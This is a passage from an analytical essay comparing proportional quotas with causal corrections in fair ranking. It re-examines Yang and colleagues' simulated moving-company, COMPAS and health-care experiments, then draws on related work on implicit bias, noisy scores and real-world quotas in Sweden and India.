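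They measured the utility loss at k = 50, 100 and 200. The pool has 10,000 applicants in the version with age and 2,000 in the others.

| Simulated data | Race quota | Correction, lifting resolving |
|---|---|---|
| Moving company, 2021 paper | close to 0 | at most 1% |
| Moving company, 2020 version | at most 1% | 3–4% |
| Age added, 2021 paper | at most 1% | at most 1% |
| Black applicants lift more, 2020 version | not given | 2–10% |
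| Half the applicants are Black men, 2020 version | not given | 1–5% |

The 2020 version doesn't say which ranking the last two ranges describe, but the context suggests the correction.

The first two rows should agree, because Yang and colleagues used the same weights, group shares and cutoffs in 2020 and 2021. The 2021 results cover 100 runs, while the 2020 version doesn't give the number of runs. More runs would make the estimate steadier but would not normally cut it to a third. Both figures are still in circulation because Yang and colleagues never revised the 2020 version, and the 2021 paper refers readers to it as the extended version.

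The published group shares fit the higher figure better. According to both versions, the correction lowers White men's representation ratio from about 1.6 to "just over 1". White men would then lose about a fifth of all places, and about two thirds of those would go to women, whose average scores are much lower. If scores are normally distributed with the same spread in every group, and zero is near the pool's average, swaps on this scale reduce Y by roughly 3%.

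### Ratios that don't fit the model

The correction should not have produced those shares. Race doesn't affect lifting in this model, so once the correction removes the direct penalty, Black and White men have the same distribution of scores and should have the same representation ratio. Instead, the ratio is 1.5 for Black men and just over 1 for White men.

Chance can't explain the difference, because the average share of places going to White men over 100 runs would typically vary by less than one percentage point. The model also implies a different ratio for both Black and White men. Women's direct penalty is only 0.12 of a total gender gap of 0.92, so removing it should leave women with about a tenth of the places and give each group of men a ratio of about 1.4. Under the same assumptions, the correction seems to have shifted Black men's scores by more than twice the racial gap.

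Two other results are puzzling. Both versions report that Black women hold between 3 and 9% of the places in the original ranking, depending on the cutoff. But the other three groups hold at least 62, 27 and 6%, which leaves Black women about 5% at most. The 2020 version also measures how far group shares are from proportional in successive prefixes of the list. The non-resolving correction removes the whole gender gap, so it should be close to parity, but by this measure it is less proportional than the resolving one.

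Neither version explains any of this. Yang and colleagues have released their code, so rerunning the experiment might settle it.

If the correction had given both groups of men a ratio of 1.4, it would have lost less than half a percent of Y by the same rough calculation, about as little as the race quota did. Most of the correction's extra loss in this experiment may therefore come from the unexplained shift rather than from the method.

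The race quota loses little utility here because the racial gap in Y is small. The gender gap is more than 11 times as large, and the quota doesn't address it. Yang and colleagues chose race because their model lets gender affect hiring through lifting, and they didn't test a quota on gender or on the four intersectional groups. A gender quota would lose about 7 or 8% on the assumptions above. So the experiment doesn't show that quotas in general lose less utility than causal corrections.

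### Adding age

The version with age gives stronger support for the correction. In this pool, White applicants are 35 years old on average and Black applicants are 45. The race quota and the correction each lost at most 1% of utility, but only the correction removed the age gap.

This is partly because the correction covered age and the quota didn't. Yang and colleagues didn't try a quota for older applicants, which might have closed some of the gap but would have required an age cutoff. The result also applies to a very selective company, since the top 50 to 200 applicants are only 0.5 to 2% of this larger pool.

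### Defendants ranked by risk

The COMPAS experiment uses real records of 4,162 defendants with at least one prior arrest. Yang and colleagues ranked them from lowest to highest risk score, as if deciding who should be released or get support services first. White men made up 25% of the pool but held 33 to 38% of the top places in the original ranking, while Black men made up 59% of the pool and held 46 to 49% of those places.

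At k = 500, 1,000 and 1,500, the causal correction lost 3 to 8% of utility when it treated prior arrests as resolving, and 3 to 10% when it didn't. Yang and colleagues expected a slightly higher loss in the second case, because that correction removes more of the effect of past discrimination and so changes the original ranking more.

At the smallest cutoff, the top 500 were all Black defendants under the non-resolving correction, although Black defendants were 69% of the pool. Under the resolving correction, the top 500 included no White men. At the larger cutoffs, every group's ratio was close to 1 under the non-resolving correction.

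Ties may explain part of this. COMPAS scores take only ten values, so even a tiny shift puts every Black defendant with the lowest score ahead of every White defendant with that score. Swapping people with equal scores loses no utility, but the smallest loss that Yang and colleagues report is 3%, so the correction must also have moved some Black defendants ahead of White defendants with lower risk scores.

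Yang and colleagues found that both corrections made the COMPAS ranking less proportional across prefixes. They expected this, since the corrections give Black men a larger share of the top places than they have of the pool. Whether the ranking became fairer in return for the lost utility therefore depends on whether one accepts the causal model. A selector who wanted proportional shares in the first 500 places would have lost utility without getting them.

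The loss percentages are hard to interpret because the loss formula assumes that high scores are good, but here the best candidates have the lowest scores. If a correction raises the average score in the top k from 2.0 to 2.1, the printed formula gives a loss of −5%. Yang and colleagues must have dropped the minus sign or reversed the scale, and they don't say which. Dropping the sign gives a loss of 5%. Reversing the scale by subtracting every score from 11, so that the safest defendants score 10 instead of 1, gives a loss of 1.1%.

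The published results include no quota for COMPAS, but they allow a partial comparison at the top 500. A race quota would reserve 345 of those places for Black defendants. The original ranking gave them 54 to 59% of the places, or at most 295, and the non-resolving correction gave them all 500. Each extra place for a Black defendant requires a swap that loses at least as much utility as the one before, so raising their number from 295 to 345 can't lose more than raising it to 500. A race quota would therefore have lost no more utility than the non-resolving correction at this cutoff, however the loss is calculated. The published figures don't support a similar argument at the larger cutoffs.

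### Health care use

The largest losses appear only in the 2020 version. In the medical survey, Yang and colleagues found that the correction lost between 13.6% and 18.8% of the total score at k = 50, 100 and 200. They attributed this to the steep drop in scores after the top 20.

The steep scores probably explain only part of the loss. This correction also changed the order within groups, which loses utility without changing any group's share. A quota that selected as many people from each group as the correction did would have lost less.

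In return, the correction balanced the four groups' selection rates and substantially raised the rate for Black women, which had been the lowest in the original ranking. It also brought the groups' average ages closer together in the top 50. They had ranged from 46 for Black men to 71 for White women, and after the correction they ranged from 55 to 70. In the top 200, however, the range of average ages widened slightly, from 10 years to 13.

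Yang and colleagues ran a race quota on the same data and thought it appropriate there because the original ranking showed a strong disparity by race. But they published only the quota's selection rates, not its utility loss. Publishing the loss would have allowed the most informative comparison in either version, with real data, large losses and both methods applied to the same ranking.

The passage on health care also contradicts the rest of the 2020 version. It gives a loss of at most 4% for COMPAS and 10% for the moving company, whereas earlier passages give up to 10% for COMPAS and 3 to 4% for the standard moving company. The health care passage may have the two numbers swapped.

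Zehlike and colleagues, two of whom also co-wrote the causal paper, describe the correction's utility loss as small and list the health data among the experiments. That description fits the moving company results, but not a loss of up to 18.8%.

### Programs that learn to rank

Yang and colleagues also trained ListNet, a standard learning-to-rank program, on original and corrected records. The table gives its average precision.

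| Training records | New records | Moving company | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | Uncorrected | 77% | 63% |
| Non-resolving correction | Uncorrected | 27% | 50% |
| Non-resolving correction | Corrected | 91% | 74% |
| Resolving correction | Uncorrected | 68% | 58% |
| Resolving correction | Corrected | 83% | 79% |

On both datasets, a program trained on corrected records did worse than the ordinary one when it ranked applicants with uncorrected records, and better when it ranked applicants with corrected ones. Yang and colleagues conclude that training on corrected rankings reduces utility, but that correcting the new records can control the loss.

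The percentages can't show how large that loss is, because the reference list almost certainly differs between rows. The rise from 77 to 91% may only mean that the corrected ranking is easier to learn. The table is better evidence that correcting only the training records does damage, and this damage was far greater for the moving company when lifting was non-resolving.

The moving company percentages are identical in the 2020 and 2021 versions, although the number of pairs of training and test sets rose from 10 to 50. Very stable results could explain this, but it is odd given that the utility loss fell from 3–4% to at most 1%.

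Yang and colleagues also checked whether the program found the right people equally well in every group. Of the people who belonged in the top k = 200, the ordinary program found 90% of the men, 95% of the White women and all of the Black women. The programs that used corrected records throughout did about as well. None of these tests included a quota, although a company could easily apply one to a program's list.

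### What quotas have cost elsewhere

Most other tests of quotas on real data have not compared them with a causal method. FA\*IR (2017) tested its quota method on several datasets and found only small distortions compared with rankings that maximize utility. It measured whether everyone selected was better qualified than everyone left out, and whether the selected people appeared in order of qualification.

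Such a lenient rule should cause only small losses. If the 16-applicant moving company protected women with FA\*IR, it would lose 1.5% of Y with four vacancies and nothing with eight. Under a proportional gender quota it would lose 3.8% and 3.6%, because the quota guarantees places to more women.

A stricter test reduces utility further. FA\*IR's test treats each place in the ranking as a separate coin toss, even though the pool shrinks as the list gets longer. *hyperFA\*IR* (Cartier van Dissel, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025) uses random draws from the actual pool instead. The group's share in these draws stays closer to the expected share, so the test flags smaller shortfalls. The difference becomes noticeable once k exceeds about 10% of the pool.

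The moving company's uncorrected top eight includes two women. If each place is treated as a fair coin toss, the chance of two or fewer women is 14%, so the list passes a single test at the 10% level. If the eight are instead drawn at random from the 16 applicants, the chance is 6.6%, and the list fails. The company would then need a third woman, so WW2 would replace BM3, which would reduce utility by 0.6%.

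Cartier van Dissel and colleagues also applied their test to students at an elite university, ranked by grades. Students from poorer families made up 58% of one cohort of 56 but were underrepresented in most of the upper part of the ranking. A fair random process would produce a result at least as extreme only 4% of the time. They measured representation rather than utility, and left a version of the test that accounts for scores to future work.

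### Twelve groups in university admissions

Quotas usually lose more utility as they cover more groups. Barnabò and colleagues (2020) studied university applications with twelve intersectional groups, which *A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning* (2023) describes as combinations of socioeconomic status, type of high school and postal region. They concluded that a university could considerably reduce the gaps in admission rates between such groups with only a small loss in the aptitude of the students it admits.

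The study's method searches for applicants with high scores while raising the representation of disadvantaged groups, and it models the trade-off between the two explicitly. Unlike a proportional quota, it can skip the swaps that lose the most utility. The study therefore shows that a university can get much of the benefit with little loss of utility, but it doesn't show that twelve exact quotas would also lose little.

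The total loss also doesn't show which groups bear it. According to Yang and colleagues, earlier work by Yang, Gkatzelis and Stoyanovich (2019) found that quotas on separate attributes, such as race and gender, can concentrate the loss in particular intersectional groups, so that strong candidates from those groups miss out more often than equally strong candidates from others. In their own experiments with the causal correction, Yang and colleagues found a smaller imbalance of this kind, 1 to 5% between groups.

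### Recent tests of fair scoring formulas

Cai adjusts the scoring weights instead of reserving places, and measures the lost utility with the same formula as Yang and colleagues. In an example with five candidates and two places, moving the weights from 50–50 to 60–40 reduces the selected pair's total score under the original weights from 1.45 to 1.425, a loss of 1.7%. Cai proves that with two scoring attributes, moving the weights further in the same direction never reduces the loss, so on either side of the original weights, no fair formula loses less utility than the nearest one.

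Cai tested the method on 7,214 COMPAS defendants and on 384,977 students who took the 2009 entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. Searching for the fair formula with the smallest loss gave clearly better results than an earlier program that accepted any fair formula within the allowed range. Results can therefore depend on how a selector meets a target as well as on which target it chooses.

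The targets in these tests were much looser than a proportional quota:

| Protected group | Share of the pool | Required share of the top k | Lowest permitted representation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black defendants | 51.2% | 40–60% | 0.78 |
| Male defendants | 80.7% | 70–90% | 0.87 |
| Black male defendants | 42.2% | 30–55% | 0.71 |
| Female students | 25.5% | 10–40% | 0.39 |
| Students in reserved categories | 39.6% | 15–65% | 0.38 |

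Reserved categories cover students from socially or economically disadvantaged backgrounds. A formula could pass with women at well under half their share of the exam candidates, so losses under these rules are weak evidence of how much utility would be lost under proportional representation. Cai checked the losses on 50 random starting formulas, including any that already met the targets. Those need no change and lose nothing, so an average over all 50 would understate the typical loss from repairing an unfair formula.

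Cai left out simulated data because it is hard to make such data reflect real bias in a meaningful way. This is a reasonable criticism of the moving company experiment, where the size of the loss depends largely on the penalties the researchers wrote into the model. With real data, however, nobody knows the true penalties, so nobody can check whether a causal correction removed the right amount.

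### A quota that improved accuracy

A quota can even improve a ranking if quality is measured by something other than the observed scores. *Fair Pairs* (2024) describes a simulation in which programs reconstruct a known correct order from many comparisons between two candidates. Applying FA\*IR afterwards, with a target share of 60% for the protected group, reduced the overall error in the reconstructed ranking. It also limited the difference in visibility between the groups, while a rival method overcorrected. But FA\*IR widened the gap between the groups in how accurately their members were ranked.

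The formula used by Yang and colleagues could never show such a gain, because it takes the observed scores as correct.

### Has anyone repeated the comparison?

No published study seems to have repeated the comparison between a quota and a causal correction. The closest later work tests causal methods alone or against other ways of adjusting the data. *Counterfactual Representations for Intersectional Fair Ranking in Recruitment* (Rus, de Rijke and Yates, 2023) trained a ranking program on counterfactual versions of candidates' profiles, then used it to rank people without giving it their protected attributes. On a dataset of biographies, this made the top positions more diverse across intersectional groups without harming performance.

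This result is more encouraging than the 27% and 68% that Yang and colleagues got when they corrected only the training records. But Rus and colleagues used different data and changed the candidates' profiles instead of applying a structural causal model to a score, so the results aren't directly comparable. In a follow-up on recruitment, *A Study of Pre-processing Fairness Intervention Methods for Ranking People*, Rus, Yates and de Rijke (2024) noted that little was known about how well fairness methods perform when they adjust the training data in advance.

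Repeating the experiments would take little new programming. The software toolkit FairDiverse now includes Yang and colleagues' method, according to its *CIFRank* documentation, and a proportional quota is easy to add. It would be most useful to measure the missing quota losses for COMPAS and the health data, and to test quotas on gender and on intersectional groups for the moving company.

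## Is there a loss when the score itself is biased?

The last two sections calculate every loss from the observed score Y, but people usually use a quota or a correction because Y may be wrong. Suppose the six points that the moving company takes off Black applicants' scores are pure bias. When the race quota gives WM3's job to BM2, the ordinary formula counts a loss of one point. But BM2 lifts 68 and WM3 lifts 63, so the company has gained five points.

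Counting such gains requires latent quality, which is what a candidate would really contribute. If latent quality is the lifting score X, and the penalties for race and gender are both bias, the four best hires are BM1, WM1, BM2 and BW1, who lift 273 in total. The eight best lift 522. Measured against those totals, the losses are:

| Method | Total lifted by the four hires | Loss with four vacancies | Loss with eight vacancies |
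|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected ranking | 267 | 2.2% | 0 |
| Race quota | 272 | 0.4% | 0 |
| Gender quota | 261 | 4.4% | 5.0% |
| Intersectional quota | 266 | 2.6% | 3.4% |
| Correction, lifting resolving | 273 | 0 | 0 |
| Correction, lifting non-resolving | 266 | 2.6% | 1.3% |

With four vacancies, the uncorrected ranking now does worse than the race quota and the resolving correction, but still better than the other three methods. With eight vacancies, it already selects the eight strongest lifters, so no method can improve on it. The gender quota does worst, partly because it still uses Y to choose among the men. It keeps WM2, who lifts 65, and drops BM1, the strongest applicant in the pool, who lifts 70.

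The resolving correction does well because the company knows the penalties exactly and the correction ranks people by the same variable that defines quality here. A different definition of quality would favour a different method. Suppose women lift less only because they have had less chance to train, and would catch up on the job. Latent quality might then be the residual, and the best four hires would be one person from each group, with a total of 46 residual points. The intersectional quota and the non-resolving correction both select those four. The resolving correction selects people with a total of 43 points, and the uncorrected ranking selects people with a total of 27.

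### When reserving one place raises quality

*Selection Problems in the Presence of Implicit Bias* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) works out when reserving a place improves a selection in absolute terms. The paper studies the Rooney Rule, which the US National Football League adopted in 2002. The rule requires a team looking for a head coach to interview at least one minority candidate, and many companies now have similar rules.

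In their model, a committee chooses k finalists and wants the highest total latent quality. It judges most applicants correctly but multiplies the quality of everyone in one group, the affected group, by the same factor below 1. With a factor of 0.5, for example, an affected applicant has to be twice as good to get the same score. Latent quality has the same distribution in both groups. The rule changes the outcome only if all k finalists would otherwise come from the unaffected group. The best affected applicant then replaces the weakest finalist. This swap raises expected quality if the newcomer is better on average than the person replaced, given that the committee scored the newcomer lower.

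The answer depends on how common exceptional people are. Kleinberg and Raghavan assume a power law, which fits lifetime citations and sales fairly well. The chance that someone's quality is at least t is t^−(1+δ), so a smaller δ means more people far above the rest. Let α be the number of affected applicants for each unaffected one. If the bias is so extreme that the committee ranks every affected applicant last, and there are two finalists and many applicants, the rule raises expected quality exactly when:

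α^(1/(1+δ)) > δ/(1+δ)

The left side is the expected quality of the best affected applicant, and the right side is that of the second-best unaffected applicant, both as fractions of the best unaffected applicant's expected quality. Suppose δ = 1 and there are 100 unaffected applicants. The second-best of them then has an expected quality of 0.5. With 36 affected applicants, the best of them has an expected quality of √0.36 = 0.6, so the rule raises the total from 1.5 to 1.6. With 16, the best has only 0.4, and the total falls to 1.4. The rule leaves the total unchanged when there are 25 affected applicants.

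Even with 36 affected applicants, the newcomer is better than the person replaced only 46% of the time. The average still rises because newcomers who are better are often much better. A company that judged the rule by how often it helped would therefore reach the wrong conclusion.

A gain is less likely when the bias is milder, because the committee's preference is then better evidence of who is stronger. With δ = 1 and 36 affected applicants for every 100 others, Kleinberg and Raghavan's full formula gives a gain only if the factor is below about 0.21, or below about 0.54 if the groups are equal in size. These are severe biases, so under a power law the model doesn't support reserving a place just because some bias exists.

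Heavier tails don't always help either. With 30 affected applicants for every 100 others and a factor of 0.1, the rule raises quality at δ = 1 but lowers it at δ = 0.5, because applicants then differ so much that the bias changes fewer decisions. If the rule raises quality with k finalists, it also does so with k + 1. When quality has an upper limit and the groups are equally large, reserving one of two places raises expected quality for any such bias, given enough applicants.

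### Recovering the true ranking

A larger quota can do more than a single reserved place. *Interventions for Ranking in the Presence of Implicit Bias* (Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi, 2020) applied the same bias model to ordered lists, with more weight on candidates near the top.

Multiplying everyone's quality in a group by the same factor leaves their order within the group unchanged, so the bias only distorts how many people from each group appear in each prefix. A selector who knew the right numbers could impose them as minimums and get a ranking as good as the true one, however large the bias. Normally those numbers depend on the latent qualities, which the selector can't see. But if latent quality has the same distribution in both groups, the affected group's expected share of any prefix equals its share of the pool. A proportional minimum in every prefix is then close to right, and calculating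 it doesn't require knowing the size of the bias.

Suppose 1,000 people apply for 100 places, half of them from the affected group, and quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1 in both groups. The committee halves the affected applicants' scores, so none of them scores above 0.5. About 250 unaffected applicants do, so unaffected applicants take all 100 places. The average quality of those selected is 0.90. A proportional minimum raises it to 0.95, which to two decimal places is the same as in a selection without bias. The results would be the same if the committee cut the affected applicants' scores by 30% instead of half.

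Celis and colleagues proved that when quality is evenly spread, the remaining shortfall shrinks towards zero as the list gets longer. They tested other distributions by simulation, including one fitted to the 2009 Indian entrance exam scores that Cai also used. They treated the exam score as true quality, multiplied women's scores by 0.25, 0.5 or 1, and ranked 100 out of 1,000 applicants. With the right minimum for women, the ranking was nearly as good as the best possible one. Minimums up to the women's share of the pool generally helped when there was bias, and without bias they did little harm unless they were very strict. This held even though men actually averaged 30.8 points and women 21.2.

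Celis and colleagues also considered the possibility that the exam underrates women. They assumed that women's true scores were high enough to make the average the same for both genders, and filled 10,000 places. Requiring between 11% and 19.4% women raised average quality, and 15% was best. A quota matching women's share of the candidates, about 25%, would have lowered quality because men's scores were still more spread out, so more men had very high scores.

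Sharma (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, extends a similar result for programs that make yes-or-no decisions. Such a program can learn the most accurate rule from biased data if it has to accept equal shares of the qualified people in each group, but only if the most accurate rule also does so. Mehrotra, Pradelski and Vishnoi (2022) found in *Selection in the Presence of Implicit Bias* that when affected groups overlap, separate minimums for each group recover only part of the lost quality.

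The loss may be modest even when measured by the biased score. In the hiring model of *Markovian Search with Ex-Ante Constraints* (2025), with 20 places and a bias factor of 0.7, parity between the groups lowers utility, as measured by the biased scores, by less than 6%. Some of that apparent loss arises because those scores undervalue the people the parity rule adds.

### When scores are noisier, not lower

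A score that is right on average for every group can still mislead if it is less precise for one of them. For example, an employer may find it harder to judge candidates from foreign universities than those from local ones. Emelianov, Gast and colleagues (2020) studied this case in *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance*. In their model, each candidate's observed score is their latent quality plus random noise, which is larger in one group. Latent quality has the same normal distribution in both groups.

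When fewer than half the candidates can get in, the noisier group takes more than its share of the places, because noise produces extreme scores. Suppose quality averages 50 with a standard deviation of 10, one group's scores are exact, and the other's contain noise with a standard deviation of 10. A score of 70 means a quality of 70 in the first group, but an expected quality of only 60 in the noisier group, since half of the lead over the average is typically luck. If the groups are equally large and a selector takes the top tenth, the results are:

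| How the selector treats the groups | Noisier group's share of places | Average quality of those selected |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the highest scores, ignoring group | 69% | 63.9 |
| Takes equal shares of each group | 50% | 65.0 |
| Discounts noisy scores to their expected quality | 31% | 65.3 |

Emelianov and colleagues proved that parity gives higher quality than ignoring group in this model, except when exactly half the candidates get in and the two methods coincide. But parity lowers quality for a selector who knows how noisy each group's scores are and already discounts them accordingly. Parity gives the noisier group fewer places than ignoring group does, but more than discounting does. That group could be a minority that the selector has little experience of judging.

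A causal correction that shifts every score in a group by a constant would do nothing here, because both groups have the same average observed score and there is no gap to remove. The correction keeps the residuals, which contain the noise.

In a test on the Indian exam data, Emelianov and colleagues again treated the exam score as true quality and added noise to it, up to ten times as much for women as for men. Parity raised average quality by up to about 30% when women's scores were much noisier and there were few places. When the noise was similar for both groups, parity lowered average quality by about 2%, because more men had very high true scores.

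They also modelled a shortlist followed by an interview that reveals true quality. Parity on the shortlist helps if the list is only slightly longer than the number of jobs, or if it includes more than half the applicants. At lengths between these, parity can do harm, but in their examples the loss never exceeded 2%, while the gains reached 40%.

An extended version, *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit and Differential Variance* (2021), also allows for bias and real differences between groups. Parity can then lower quality over a middle range of cutoffs, even for a selector who ignores group. It can also lower quality at small cutoffs if one group's scores vary more because its true quality varies more. The extra high scorers in that group are then truly strong, and parity turns some of them away. The paper proves a limit on how much parity can lower quality for a selector who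 correctly discounts noisy scores.

The analysis so far assumes that candidates' quality is fixed. In *Fairness in Selection Problems with Strategic Candidates* (2022), candidates decide how hard to work in response to the selection rule. Discounting noisy scores without a parity rule is then no longer guaranteed to be best.

### What each remedy has to assume

A proportional quota doesn't require an estimate of the bias, but it relies on the assumption that latent quality has roughly the same distribution in every group. In the moving company, this assumption is nearly true for race, since the Black applicants lift 58 on average and the White applicants 57. The race quota therefore comes within one point of the best four hires. The assumption is false for gender, because the men lift about 63 on average and the women 52.5. The gender quota corrects for that real difference as if it were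 bias and loses 12 points.

A causal correction can remove the bias and leave the real difference alone, but only if the company can tell the two apart. Suppose hidden work experience masks the penalty for women, as in the earlier example. The company would then correct only for race, restoring six points to each Black applicant. BW1's corrected score would be 64 and WM2's 65, so WM2 would get the last job although BW1 lifts more, and the company would lose 0.4%. If the company instead treated the whole gender gap as bias, it would get the non-resolving ranking and lose 2.6%.

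The company could also be wrong that the score is biased. If the deducted points reflect something real about the work, then Y is latent quality, the ordinary losses apply, and leaving the ranking alone is best.

It is hard to tell from past decisions which assumption is right. Kleinberg and Raghavan show how to estimate the bias from a hiring record, but only by assuming that the groups are alike in quality. Suppose a firm makes one hire a year from equally large groups, and only two of its ten hires come from the affected group. With δ = 1, the most likely explanation in their model is that the firm halves that group's scores. If the groups differ in quality, the same record could come from a firm with much less bias, or none.

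So a selector who suspects bias but can't measure it has a reason to prefer a quota. Celis and colleagues add that rescaling scores fails against deliberate discrimination, because an interviewer who expects the correction can give one group even lower scores. A quota prevents this evasion at the shortlist stage, but they acknowledge that it can't stop a hostile manager from rejecting everyone the quota adds.

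Their result also depends on the bias leaving the order within each group unchanged. If a committee marks down mothers but not other women, a quota for women will favour women without children, including some who are weaker than the mothers they displace.

### The quality of people selected under real quotas

Outside simulations, researchers can't observe latent quality directly, so they use a later measure of performance or a better indicator of ability. In 1993, Sweden's Social Democrats required local parties to alternate men and women on the ballot, which amounts to a prefix quota of one half. *Gender Quotas and the Crisis of the Mediocre Man* (Besley, Folke and colleagues, 2017) uses population-wide earnings records to estimate the competence of politicians in 7 parties and 290 municipalities over ten elections from 1982 to 2014. Male politicians' competence rose most where the quota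 raised women's share most. Besley and colleagues attribute much of this to mediocre male leaders resigning.

That effect is not part of the models above, where a quota changes who gets the places but not who runs the selection. The evidence is also limited, because earnings are an imperfect measure of ability and don't show how well anyone governed.

India provides evidence on job performance. The Indian Administrative Service, the country's elite bureaucracy, recruits through a highly competitive exam but reserves at least half of its posts for three categories of disadvantaged groups. In *Does Affirmative Action Worsen Bureaucratic Performance?*, Bhavnani and Lee (2019) compared districts run by officers recruited through this quota with other districts. Their main measure was the number of households that received the 100 days of paid work guaranteed by a national anti-poverty programme.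 Senior officers may end up in districts that suit them, so they used early-career postings, which are close to random.

Districts with quota recruits did no worse on this measure, on road building or on how quickly officials approved projects sponsored by legislators. Exam rank had only a slight, statistically insignificant association with performance. Among officers with similar ranks, those from disadvantaged groups did better than the rest. They had done worse in the interview, where examiners can guess a candidate's caste fairly easily, than in the written papers. Bhavnani and Lee take this as a sign that the interview understates their quality.

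Another explanation is that these officers run an anti-poverty programme well because they know the people it serves. The results for roads and legislators' projects, which also benefit better-off people, make this less likely to be the full explanation. The design estimates the effect of replacing one early-career officer with another, so it can't show what would happen if the service abolished its quota.

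Two other Indian studies found no general decline. Deshpande and Weisskopf (2014) examined reserved senior posts on the Indian Railways between 1980 and 2002. According to The Wire, they found no fall in productivity and, if anything, a slight rise. *Does affirmative action in politics hinder performance?* studied a large state that randomly chose which elected posts to reserve for a middle-ranked caste group. Overall, the quota didn't affect the delivery of public projects.

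Evidence from the United States is less favourable. Bhavnani and Lee cite one study in which more diverse police departments performed poorly, and another in which costs fell after affirmative action for government contractors ended. They also cite two studies that found lower performance ratings for minority federal employees, but a supervisor's rating is another observed score and may be biased in the same way.

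## Which protected attribute should the quota cover?

When quality was measured by lifting, the race quota came within a point of the best four hires, while the gender quota fell 12 points short. The company could have predicted this from its causal model, in which race lowers the score only through a penalty unrelated to the work, but gender lowers it mostly through lifting.

Yang and colleagues used the same reasoning when they gave their simulated company a quota on race alone. They call this choice reasonable because it implies that race should not affect the outcome while gender may. They make that judgement explicit in their causal model. A company that sets a quota without a model makes the same kind of judgement but doesn't have to write it down or defend it.

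### Checking each path

Their reasoning suggests a procedure for any protected attribute:

1. List every path by which the attribute affects the score.
2. Decide whether each path is a legitimate basis for selection.
3. Estimate how much of the gap between groups comes from each path.
4. Consider a proportional quota if most of the gap comes from illegitimate paths.

The moving company has three paths to check:

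| Path | Gap in the invented pool | Gap in Yang and colleagues' simulation | Legitimate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race, directly | 6 points | 0.08 | No |
| Gender, directly | 2 points | 0.12 | No |
| Gender, through lifting | 10 points | 0.80 | Yes, if the company accepts lifting |

The whole effect of race is illegitimate, while the illegitimate part of the gender gap is a sixth of it in the invented pool and 13% in the simulation. A proportional gender quota would cancel the entire gap, including the part the company accepts, so race is the better choice for a quota under this procedure.

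Women still have grounds for complaint, because the direct penalty in the simulation is larger for them than for Black applicants, and a race quota leaves it in place. The company could stop applying the penalty, or use a causal correction to restore the lost points. It could also set a lower target for women. If it ranked applicants by lifting alone, women would get one of four jobs or two of eight, so it could reserve a quarter of the places for them. With eight vacancies this would change nothing, because the uncorrected top eight already includes two women.

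### Who decides which paths are legitimate?

Yang and colleagues say that an organisation using their method must first decide which attributes to protect, how to define them, which outcome to rank by and which mediators to accept for each attribute. They point out that almost any approach to fairness involves such choices. As a safeguard, they propose the inclusive vetting process described earlier. The moving company shouldn't decide alone, because it doesn't have to correct any path it declares legitimate.

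A woman who applied could challenge the company's judgement. She might agree that movers have to lift but argue that the test demands more than the job does, since crews use trolleys and carry heavy furniture in pairs. She might also argue that a few weeks of training would close much of the gap. An opponent of the race quota might claim that the six points reflect something that matters for the work.

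Zehlike and colleagues describe two worldviews behind such disputes. On the first, "what you see is what you get", scores measure people's qualifications without distortion, and judging everyone by the same observable standard is enough. On the second, "we're all equal", groups are alike in what matters and the scores mismeasure some of them. Someone with the second view can adjust the scores at the point of selection or try to equalise opportunities much earlier in life. A gap in scores is compatible with both worldviews, so it alone can't settle the dispute.

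For the COMPAS risk scores, the case for a race quota depends on whether prior arrests count as a resolving mediator, which Yang and colleagues acknowledge is debated. If they don't, both the direct path from race to the score and the path through prior arrests are illegitimate, and a race quota fits. If they do, only the direct path is illegitimate, and the case for a quota depends on how large the effect along that path is.

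The procedure also misses gaps that don't come from a causal path. For example, if Rho and colleagues' graph of the COMPAS data is right, the procedure would recommend no quota for race. Anyone who considers the racial gap in those scores unfair would need to justify a quota on grounds other than causal paths.

### How a quota can hurt another group

A quota lowers the score cutoff for everyone in the group it helps and raises it for everyone else. People outside that group who are disadvantaged in some other way are therefore most at risk of losing a place in the top k.

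The moving company's Black men are in this position under a gender quota. Without a quota, the company fills eight vacancies with four Black and four White applicants. A gender quota replaces BM2 and BM3 with WW2 and WW3, which leaves two Black and six White hires and creates a racial gap that the original list did not have. The lowest score that gets a man hired rises from 54 to 63, so BM2 misses out with 62. He lifts 68, more than anyone in the pool except BM1 and WM1, and would have scored 68 without the racial penalty.

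*Quota-based debiasing can decrease representation of already underrepresented groups* (Smirnov, Lemmerich and Strohmaier, 2020) describes a worse case, the "debiasing paradox", in which a quota hurts the group that was already worst off. The model uses coloured stars and circles, but it is easier to follow with one of the paper's motivating examples, the wage penalty for mothers.

Suppose half the candidates are women and half look after children. A fraction f of the men and 1 − f of the women look after children, with f = 0.2 in the main example. True quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and doesn't differ between groups. Evaluators deduct 1.5 from the score of anyone who looks after children and add a purely hypothetical bonus of 0.5 to every woman's score.

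Someone who compares only men and women will conclude that the evaluators are biased against women, who score 0.4 lower on average. The childcare penalty affects 80% of women and 20% of men, so it lowers women's average by 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9 more than men's. The bonus gives back only 0.5. In general, women appear to be behind whenever

childcare penalty > bonus for women ÷ (1 − 2f)

With these numbers, the penalty has to exceed 0.83, and it does. A gender quota then takes places from men, including the men who look after children and get the penalty without the bonus. If the selector takes the top fifth of all candidates, the shares selected are:

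| Group | Share of the pool | Selected without a quota | Selected with a gender quota |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women without childcare duties | 10% | 49.6% | 59.1% |
| Men without childcare duties | 40% | 30.5% | 24.6% |
| Women with childcare duties | 40% | 6.6% | 10.2% |
| Men with childcare duties | 10% | 2.2% | 1.4% |

An unbiased selection would take 20% of every group. The quota helps the most favoured group and takes away about a third of the least favoured group's places. Average quality still rises slightly, from 1.18 to 1.20 standard deviations above the mean (an unbiased selection would reach 1.40), so a selector who tracked only average performance would think the quota had worked.

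Smirnov and colleagues found that a quota can also lower average quality when evaluators have no gender bias but are strongly biased against something that correlates with gender. Suppose they never select anyone with childcare duties. Without a quota, they take the best 40% of everyone else. With a gender quota, they have to take every woman without childcare duties, however weak, and average quality falls from 0.97 to 0.64.

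The condition for the paradox compares averages, so it doesn't hold at every cutoff. Women would already have more than half the places in the top 0.1% of this pool, and a proportional quota there would take places away from them.

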